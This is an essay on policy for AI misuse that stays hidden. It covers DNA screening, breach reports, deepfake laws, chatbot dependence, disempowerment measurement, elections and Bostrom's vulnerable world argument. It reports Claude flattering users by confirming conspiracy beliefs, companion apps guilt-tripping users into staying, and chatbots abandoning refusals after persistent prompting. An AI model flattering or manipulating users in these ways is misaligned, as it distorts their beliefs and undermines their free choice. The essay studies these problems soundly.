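Voluntary screening has done badly in tests. In 2006 journalists bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't properly vetted them. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

AI may also help people disguise an order. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the rewritten versions that seemed most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been dangerous. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rewriting may soon make screening based on fixed lists obsolete.

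Even perfect screening software doesn't help if a supplier doesn't use it. Suppose nine of ten suppliers screen carefully and one doesn't screen at all. An attacker who tries them in random order will eventually find the careless one if the others refuse without reporting it. If the careful suppliers report every refusal and the police stop the attacker after the first report, the attacker succeeds only by picking the careless supplier first, which has a 10% chance. If the police act only after three reports, the chance is 30%. Reporting therefore adds a lot to refusal. But an attacker who already knows which supplier is careless will go straight there, and only a rule that covers every supplier can prevent that.

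The American policy doesn't do this. Laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding, including the person at home, can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one that covers all suppliers.

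*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article for China Science Daily, collects American experts' views of the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt also welcomed the policy, but worried about the minimum length and about customers who split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may buy back but don't have to. She added that DNA can be modified without synthesizing it from scratch.

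Peresson and Stadler suggest that new benchtop machines should report data such as who uses them and how often, which could reveal an order split into pieces that each look harmless. They also note that the main international screening standard covers double-stranded DNA but not RNA.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* sorts countries into those with formal screening rules, those that rely on guidance and those with neither. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined an industry group whose members agree to screen. Mehta and Hopkins hope that American rules will spread through trade, because American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers want to sell to them. They wrote before the November policy came out. That policy binds only federally funded buyers, so it gives foreign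 suppliers a weaker reason to change than a law covering the whole American market would.

### Break-ins that the victim can see

An attacker who uses a local model to plan a break-in leaves no record with an AI provider, but the victim may notice the break-in. A company's systems record logins, file transfers and unfamiliar programs. The company has a strong reason to check these records, though many small organisations have nobody to do it.

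Several governments saw more of these attacks in autumn 2026. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but used no new methods.

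Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as reported in Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

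These reports make it very likely that attacks increased, since three governments independently noticed it within a few weeks. They are weaker evidence of how much AI contributed. At the spring rate, Japan would have received at most about 107 reports in 16 days, so there were at least 720 extra. Many of these probably involved AI, but a breach report describes what happened to the victim's systems, and victims seldom know what software attackers ran on their own computers. Hundreds of extra reports in a fortnight could also come from one flaw in a widely used product, whether or not the attackers used AI, or from companies looking for breaches more carefully or reporting them more promptly.

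The British finding is more informative about AI's role because it identifies the kinds of model involved. It also shows that the attackers came from two classes, local users of open models and hidden customers of hosted ones, but not what share came from each. A government would need that number to decide whether to spend money on vetting resellers or on slowing the spread of open-weight models.

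Defenders often don't need to know whether an attacker used AI. A company that detects a stranger copying its customer database should disconnect the stranger whether or not an AI wrote the code. The same is true of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI tool that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Such a tool would be a poor spam filter, but a spam filter only has to recognise that a message is fraudulent, whether or not an AI wrote it.

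Downstream checks don't need to detect AI involvement, so they still work when its use is hidden. For the same reason, their records are a poor measure of how much AI contributes to harm.

### Images made at home

Image generators can produce images of child sexual abuse and sexual images of real people without their consent. When someone uses a downloaded generator, nobody else sees this happen. Others usually see the images only when the maker shares them, and by then somebody may already have been hurt.

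Most laws therefore target distribution. Nearly all American states now ban sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison if they show an adult and three if they show a child. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

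The removal duty can limit how many people see an image, but the victim has to find it first. LawAI argues that the burden of such remedies falls first on victims, some of whom can't afford a lawyer or a long dispute. The short deadline also gives platforms a reason to remove images without checking them carefully, so they will probably remove some lawful ones too.

Platforms can search for abuse images without waiting for a complaint. They already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. To find new images, platforms need classifiers, which produce some false alarms. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that generators could add invisible watermarks, which would make sharing easier to detect without restricting ordinary use. Watermarking works best when the generator runs on a provider's servers, because someone running it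 on their own computer may be able to remove the watermark.

Other laws ban making or possessing the images, whether or not anyone shares them. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Police have almost no chance of detecting this in a private home, so the penalty alone can't deter many people. Such laws are more useful after police have found the person in some other way and can bring charges for what is on the computer.

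That happened in Wisconsin, where Instagram reported a man for sending AI-generated abuse images to a teenager. Prosecutors accused him of making thousands more at home. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, because the Supreme Court decided in 1969 that the Constitution protects possession of obscene material at home. The judge kept the charges for producing and sending the images, and the government appealed the dismissal. In the United States, the part of the activity that nobody can see may therefore also be the hardest to punish.

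Laws against tools have a more visible target. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, set a sentence of up to five years for possessing, making or distributing AI tools designed to generate child abuse images. A person can hide such a tool at home, but a business that sells one has to advertise and take payments. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites that had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California.

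Selling the images also exposes people. In February 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation across 19 countries. The operation began with a Danish man who made AI-generated abuse images and charged a small fee for online access to them. Investigators had identified 273 suspects by then, most through their connection with his site. Someone who made similar images but never bought, sold or sent anything would not have appeared in that investigation.

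### How much warning each case gives

Each of these harms has a visible step, but the amount of warning it gives varies a lot.

| | Hidden step | First sign to others | Has the harm begun? | Time left to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Asking for help with a pathogen | An order for DNA or equipment | No | Probably weeks, while the laboratory work continues |
| Cyberattack | Planning the attack and writing code | Unusual activity in the target's network | Partly: the attacker is inside, but may not have taken anything | Days at best, and sometimes less than an hour |
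| Abusive images | Generating the image | A post, message or sale | Usually | None for that image, though others can stop it spreading |

DNA screening provides the most valuable signal because it comes before anyone is hurt, but it comes only once. If the supplier misses the order, the next thing outsiders notice may be people falling ill. By contrast, a company that misses the first sign of a break-in may get another when the attacker moves to a second machine or starts copying files, unless the attacker works too fast for anyone to respond.

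Defenders also learn at very different rates. Security teams learn which alarms work from thousands of break-ins a year, and platforms get similar practice with images. Biosecurity staff have tests and a few historical cases, but no series of AI-assisted attacks to learn from. Preventing engineered viruses therefore relies on a check that has had little testing against real attackers.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

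People who misuse AI usually try to hide it, so the cases that become public aren't typical. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the study of malicious use into three stages. Researchers first ask whether a system could be used for some harmful purpose, then how well it performs, and finally whether anyone uses it that way. Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects at the last stage, because researchers are observing behaviour designed to be secret.

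A made-up example shows how large these effects could be. Suppose 100 criminals use hosted models and 100 use local ones. Providers catch 30 of the first group, while investigators discover AI use by 3 of the second, perhaps by seizing a computer. The public then knows of 33 cases, 30 of which (91%) involve hosted models. Anyone who took these cases as typical would conclude that local models account for only 9% of the misuse, when they account for half.

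Trends in known cases can also be misleading. If 50 of the criminals using hosted models switch to local ones, the expected number of known cases falls from 33 to 19.5. Misuse would appear to have dropped by 41% even though nobody had stopped.

The number of reports also rises when someone starts looking. The American clearing house for child abuse reports received 67,000 reports involving AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while checking data for training its models. The increase therefore came mostly from Amazon's search and is little evidence of how many people were generating images.

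This kind of bias also affects the debate about terrorism. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many expected threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

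The argument from history doesn't depend on catching anyone who uses AI, so the bias affects it less than it affects a count of known cases. But the argument may not stay reassuring for long, because capable models are themselves becoming cheap and easy to adapt. The absence of a known attack is also better evidence about large attacks than about abandoned plans. A large AI-assisted bombing or epidemic would be hard to miss, but a group that used a local model to plan something and then gave up would leave almost nothing to find.

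### Predictions about a first attack

Researchers can reduce one kind of bias by writing down what they expect before it happens. In a Belfer Center study published on October 15, 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich do this for the first major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help. Their study is a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out why. They examine how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They describe two hypothetical attacks and end with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

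Including distributors is sensible, since the companies that host and share open-weight models are among the few parties between a developer and someone running a model at home. Making the predictions falsifiable is also useful, because almost any account of a disaster's causes can seem obvious afterward, and a dated list makes it harder for experts to claim they had expected whatever happened. A single attack would still be weak evidence about attacks in general.

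Testing the predictions will also depend on what investigators can find. If the attackers used a downloaded model and destroyed the computer, investigators may find no sign of AI. The first attack that people recognise as AI-enabled may therefore not be the first one, and it is more likely to involve a hosted model than attacks in which the use of AI goes unnoticed.

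## Harm spread over ordinary private use

If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a virus, anyone who reads that one message can see the threat. If someone asks how to answer a text from an ex-partner, a monitor would rightly let the question pass. But if that person asks about every text for a year and can no longer write one alone, they may have been harmed, even though no single message was harmful.

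Secret misuse also differs because someone knows about it. Staff at the company that posed as thousands of invented people on dating apps could have exposed the scheme, whereas a person can slowly become dependent on a chatbot without anyone, including that person, realising it.

The harm can also build up across many people. Suppose a chatbot raises each user's chance of voting for one candidate by one percentage point. Nobody would notice this in themselves, but among ten million voters it would shift about 100,000 votes. To detect the effect, researchers could give the chatbot to a random half of a sample and compare how the two halves voted. In a close race, they would need about 39,000 people in each half for an 80% chance of finding it.

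| Harm | Who could notice it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence and worsening mental illness | Family and doctors; the provider | Family and doctors rarely see the conversations, and the provider sees little else |
| Handing over decisions | The provider; sometimes the user, afterwards | What the user would have decided alone |
| Lost skills | Teachers who give supervised tests | How students use AI at home |
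| Political persuasion and misinformation | Researchers who question the chatbots | What real voters ask, and what they do with the answers |

### Dependence and mental illness

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. The service had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the internet ethicist Irina Raicu, so these shares represent roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

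False alarms matter a lot when real cases are this rare, as in the search for malicious users. If a classifier caught every real case of psychosis or mania but also wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 other users, the estimated share would be 0.07% when the true share was 0.02%.

Even a perfect count of cases wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had made anyone's mental health worse. People developed psychosis long before chatbots existed, and someone in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. Researchers can learn more by following the same people over time.

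*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Those who did spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. The link through reduced time in person was very small, with each standard deviation of additional chatbot use (roughly the typical gap between a user and the average) associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

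Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so their data can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or people who had lost friends turned to chatbots. More than 60% of the original participants didn't return, and they may have fared differently.

Random assignment solves the first of these problems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is a useful check on the claim that companions are inherently addictive, but it is weak evidence about the people at most risk, because a trial of this size would probably include nobody from a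 group that makes up 0.07% of users.

### Handing over decisions

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best measurement of people letting a chatbot decide for them. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what users truly value or what they do next.

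They used a method that lets a company count patterns in private conversations without having staff read them all:

- A small Claude model discards conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as routine programming.
- A larger model rates each remaining conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and describes what happened in the more serious ones.
- Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone word for word.

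Anthropic could learn from this that about 50 people had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude, and that many regretted it, without learning who they were. In a test, though, the first step missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

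Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The most common mechanism was flattery, in which Claude confirmed what users already believed, for example that their relatives and the government were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential for any of the harms studied appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software.

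The study's largest gap is that it considered each conversation separately, for privacy reasons. Suppose somebody asks Claude to make five small decisions a day, each in a new conversation. The method might rate all 150 of that month's conversations "mild". The study's scale rates handing over actions as severe when someone delegates many decisions in different areas of life, which a single conversation will seldom reveal. The study therefore probably misses much of the harm that builds up slowly.

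Sharma and colleagues also discuss a larger version of this harm, called gradual disempowerment. As AI does more of the work in the economy and culture, people could lose their influence over both, even if each decision to use AI was sensible. They suggest that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI, whose work may reflect nobody's considered values. Counting conversations can't measure gradual disempowerment, because it depends on who still influences institutions.

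### Lost skills

Homework done by AI often looks like good homework, so teachers need to see what students can do without AI. In a 2025 RAND survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school.

In a November 2026 Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of 1,686 papers about AI in education. An earlier review had found 20 of these. The other 32 came from a set of 868 newer papers, which an AI model screened before researchers checked the 97 most promising.

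Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand new material than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American college students wrote better essays with AI, but those who mainly used it for drafting lost the advantage when they later wrote without it. Other American college students who used general chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI.

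One study measured students' AI use without seeing any of their chats. An online maths platform had some problems written as text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and others based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. On supervised tests, where using AI was difficult, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. This suggests that they had been using AI to skip the practice.

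Students may not notice the loss. In several studies, they found working with AI easier or more pleasant but learned no more than other students. The studies also provide little evidence about slow decline, because most involve university students and none yet shows whether gains last beyond a short period. None would include a student who stops practising at 12 and discovers the consequences at 20.

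### Elections

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in Iowa Public Radio's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Outsiders can study the accuracy of chatbots' answers more easily than dependence, since anyone can ask a chatbot how to register to vote and check the answer.

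The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on election questions in October 2026 for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting, says that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its API. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API and website and found similar answers.

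In a separate test in September, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English, about twice the October figure. Most of the difference comes from definitions, since the October figure doesn't count incomplete or unclear answers as errors. These made up 16% of all answers in the September test, while 12% were inaccurate or outdated, slightly fewer than in October.

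Chatbots that make errors may not leave voters worse informed, because voters also find mistakes elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. The institute also surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote.

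These results are compatible with the American tests. The British trials covered issues such as immigration and vaccines, where people can learn from a mostly correct answer, whereas a single wrong date for a registration deadline can keep someone from voting. The British sessions were also short and involved only a few models.

The risk from persuasion is harder to dismiss. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and people could change someone's mind about British policies, in experiments with 6,923 people. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI moved agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared,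 so the advantage seems to come mostly from supplying more information faster.

More information isn't necessarily more accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) described earlier experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, in which methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In all of these experiments, the AI was instructed to persuade. They show what a campaign or a company could do, but not that ordinary chatbots are doing it. If a provider made its chatbot lean slightly towards one party, the change would be hard to notice in any one conversation, but outsiders might detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions. MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day in 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025).

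### What companies choose to publish

Outside researchers can collect a chatbot's answers to their own questions, but only the provider knows what everyone else asks. Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations between September 21 and 27. Outsiders can't convert this share into a number of voters without knowing the total number of conversations. The week was also more than a month before election day, when more people may have asked.

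The company decides what to count, when to count it, and what to call a problem. OpenAI's main figures are shares of weekly users, whereas Anthropic's study counts conversations, so the two can't be compared to see which chatbot encourages more dependence. The unit matters even within one company. OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment is 0.15% of users but only 0.03% of messages. If a company doesn't measure a harm, or doesn't publish the result, outsiders may have no figure. When people run a model on their own hardware, the developer has no usage data to count either.

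AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* shows that outsiders can help improve a chatbot's safeguards if they have enough access. The organization's researchers helped make Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German substantially more reliable, but limited access to data greatly restricted their work on other chatbots.

Better access would let researchers compare a person's conversations over several months with outside evidence, such as exam results or a doctor's assessment. Some users might agree to share their histories. A provider could also run an independent researcher's analysis on its own computers and release only the totals. But volunteers may differ from other users, and an analysis run by the provider still requires trust in its records. It would also mean combining one person's conversations over time,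 which Anthropic's study avoided for privacy reasons.

### Rules for products and users

A provider can change how its chatbot responds to everyone at once, without identifying anyone. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to direct people in crisis to professional help and to encourage users who are attached to it to spend time with other people. It also added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI estimates that answers falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. Clinicians who compared the new answers with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones. These figures don't show whether users became less dependent or recovered faster.

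Product rules can also fail when users persist. NPR asked five chatbots for voting advice while posing as different New York voters. All five refused at first, but four gave lists of candidates to consider after two or three prompts, including claims that the user was in a hurry.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to tolerate dependence. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than usual. A company that trains its models on such ratings could reinforce the disempowering behaviour it should be trying to prevent.

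An age limit can be enforced without identifying harmful conversations, because it depends only on the user's age. It could protect many people, since about three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues. But teenagers can lie about their age, and a reliable check would require adults to prove theirs too. An age limit also wouldn't protect adults who become dependent.

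Repeated surveys can detect a change across a population, and trials can help find its cause. Both methods lag behind changes in AI, because participants may be using a different model by the time a year-long trial ends. Comparison groups that don't already use AI are also becoming harder to find.

### The school bans of September 2026

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI. New York banned it in classes up to eighth grade for the school year and allowed high school students a limited set of approved tools (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the district's total (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles suspended generative AI on district devices for a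 year for all of its estimated 378,000 students.

Both districts blocked ChatGPT on school equipment around the start of 2023 and were moving towards a more permissive policy by that August. This time they face organised parents and teachers who would resist a reversal. In New York, a campaign group welcomed the ban but objected that it still allows AI pilots in some schools and places few limits on staff.

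A school can enforce these rules in a classroom, where teachers can see the screens, and on its own laptops and network, but not on a parent's computer at home, where students do the homework that AI can most easily do for them. The maths platform study suggests that schools might base more of the grade on supervised work, which doesn't require watching anyone at home. Students would then have a reason to practise, and those who haven't practised would find out sooner that they need to.

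The bans also have a drawback, because they rule out AI as a tutor as well as a ghostwriter, and the evidence for tutoring is somewhat more favourable. A student with a helpful parent may still benefit from AI tutoring at home, while a student without one may use AI only to get finished answers.

New York's rule could at least produce better evidence. Researchers could compare how test results change in eighth grade, where the ban applies, and in ninth, where it doesn't. But if students in both grades use AI equally at home, the comparison would measure only the effect of AI at school, so a small difference wouldn't show that AI is harmless.

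### The objection from free choice

Adults are allowed to waste their time, follow bad advice and forget how to do things. Many people have forgotten how to navigate by the stars since they got satellite navigation, and Sharma and colleagues don't count that as disempowerment. People who find decisions exhausting may be better off leaving some of them to a chatbot. On this view, a regulator that calls this harm is only substituting its own preferences for the user's, and the favourable ratings are evidence for the user's judgement.

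Part of the reply is that some users later reject the choice themselves. People who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "it wasn't me". But regret is an incomplete test, because most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still held those beliefs and so did not yet see a reason for regret.

Products can also influence people's decisions to keep using them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These messages significantly increased engagement. An adult can freely choose to start using a companion app, but this kind of manipulation makes the decision to continue less free.

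The objection is persuasive in the case of a well-informed adult whose use affects nobody else, and it counts heavily against bans. It is much weaker for a ten-year-old who can't yet judge which skills they will need. It also doesn't cover elections, because people who have never used a chatbot must live under a government that others chose with the help of chatbots. And it doesn't justify companies withholding figures on dependence, which adults would need to choose well.

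## What to do about activity that cannot be seen

Nobody can watch what the person at home asks a downloaded model, but a government can still try to prevent the outbreak. It can keep capable models from reaching people, monitor private activity more closely, or prepare society so that an attack fails or does less damage. The last option builds resilience, a society's ability to block, absorb or recover from a harm it did not stop at the source.

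### How long restriction can last

Restriction is easiest while only a few organisations can build a dangerous model, and that doesn't last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3 required.

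If training costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years and $1 million in six. A government that restricts models above a fixed level of ability would have to regulate more developers, and smaller ones, every year, and perhaps eventually private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider that impractical and undesirable. Restricting only the most capable current models stays feasible for longer, but it lets each dangerous ability spread once the models that have it are no longer among the most capable.

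So restriction mostly delays the threat, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for making bombs easier to build. But he doesn't think good timing is enough if destroying things is permanently easier than protecting them, and in that case he considers a far more drastic response.

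### The vulnerable world argument

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks we were lucky that physics didn't allow this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree, or a mixed blessing), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

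The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom describes several kinds, and the one that matters most for hidden AI use is a technology that gives small groups the power of mass destruction. His argument about it has five steps:

1. If technological development continues, an individual or small group may become able to cause mass destruction, either because one attack can kill billions or because smaller attacks are so easy that hundreds will happen.
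2. Some people would use that power even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million.
3. Penalties don't deter these people. Secrecy fails once the knowledge spreads or somebody rediscovers it, and controls on materials fail if the materials are already everywhere.
4. No state today can monitor its population well enough to stop nearly everyone who begins preparing such an attack.
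5. Preventing devastation would therefore take extremely effective policing, based on real-time surveillance, in every country.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

The policing would have to be almost perfect. Suppose one in a million of the world's eight billion people, or 8,000 people, each made one attempt, and a single success would kill billions. A system that stopped 99.9% of the attempts would still let eight through on average. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000.

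Reducing the number of would-be attackers lowers the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need one attacker, ten or several hundred to devastate civilisation. If each factor of ten in the range is equally likely, and there are currently enough attackers to meet any requirement in the range, halving their number lowers the risk by log₁₀(2) divided by the number of factors of ten. That is 10% for a range of three factors and 5% for a range of six, which matches Bostrom's estimate of 5% or 10%. The same arithmetic applies to a surveillance system that catches half of all attackers, which would remove perhaps a tenth of the risk while intruding on everyone's life.

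Bostrom sketches a system that might do better, the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He calculates that covering the whole world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of world output. The system would make local use of AI observable without breaking encryption, because the cameras would record what the person typed and what the model answered.

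### Power, feasibility and the missing black ball

One objection is that somebody would abuse this. Bostrom himself warns that despots could use it to prevent rebellions, that a majority could impose its views on everyone else, and that people who know they are on record might stop saying anything unusual. He also imagines that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

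He suggests building the system in advance but leaving it mostly unused, with several independent parties having to approve any search. He accepts that this still risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government only has to switch the system on. He replies that building it carefully in calm times might keep people from building a more dangerous one in a panic. That is possible, but it assumes that the safeguards would survive the panic, when the pressure to remove them would be greatest.

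Staffing such a system would be relatively easy. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would receive 800,000 false alarms a day worldwide, which 16,000 officers could handle at 50 cases each. Telling harmful activity from harmless activity would be much harder, because a scientist growing a virus for a vaccine makes many of the same movements as an attacker. Universal cameras would only make an attack's preparations easier to observe, while Bostrom says that feasibility also depends on how long the preparations take and whether anyone can distinguish them from permitted behaviour.

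Every country would also have to take part, since one that refused would be a safe place to prepare an attack. Bostrom therefore argues for strong global governance as well. But he points out that decades of shared fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament, and states have resisted inspections much less intrusive than these.

A more basic question is whether any black ball exists. Bostrom calls this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. A comment on the EA Forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that critics often read Bostrom as simply recommending mass surveillance. According to the comment, he calls it necessary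 only if a certain kind of technology appears, such as one that lets a single malicious person start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks overall, and says that the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

A technology doesn't have to be easy to use to meet Bostrom's definition. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that the world would count as vulnerable. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. An AI model that reduced the work of making such a pathogen to this level would meet the definition, even though the group would still need a laboratory.

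A group that needs a laboratory also needs supplies, and monitoring those supplies doesn't require putting a camera on everyone. Bostrom suggests starting with measures of this kind, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely watched companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. As long as a dangerous project has to pass through such places, monitoring them is much better than monitoring private homes. His argument for watching everyone applies only when a project can avoid all such places.

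More surveillance would also do little about dependence on chatbots or lost skills, because providers already have the full conversations and can't tell which ones are harmful. Bostrom's argument doesn't require more surveillance here either. He sees no need to intercept every act when many people each add a little to a harm that builds up slowly, as with carbon emissions.

### Reducing the harm instead

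Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its effects into five stages: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, this causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider consequences. Restriction acts on the first two stages. Adaptation, as they call it, takes the spread of the ability as given and acts on the last three stages through avoidance, defence and remedy.

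| | What it does | Deceptive emails to a company's staff | Fake media in an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff contact details private | Make interference a crime; have platforms check that users are human |
| Defence | Stops the use from succeeding | Train staff; let few people open sensitive files | Attach records of where images come from |
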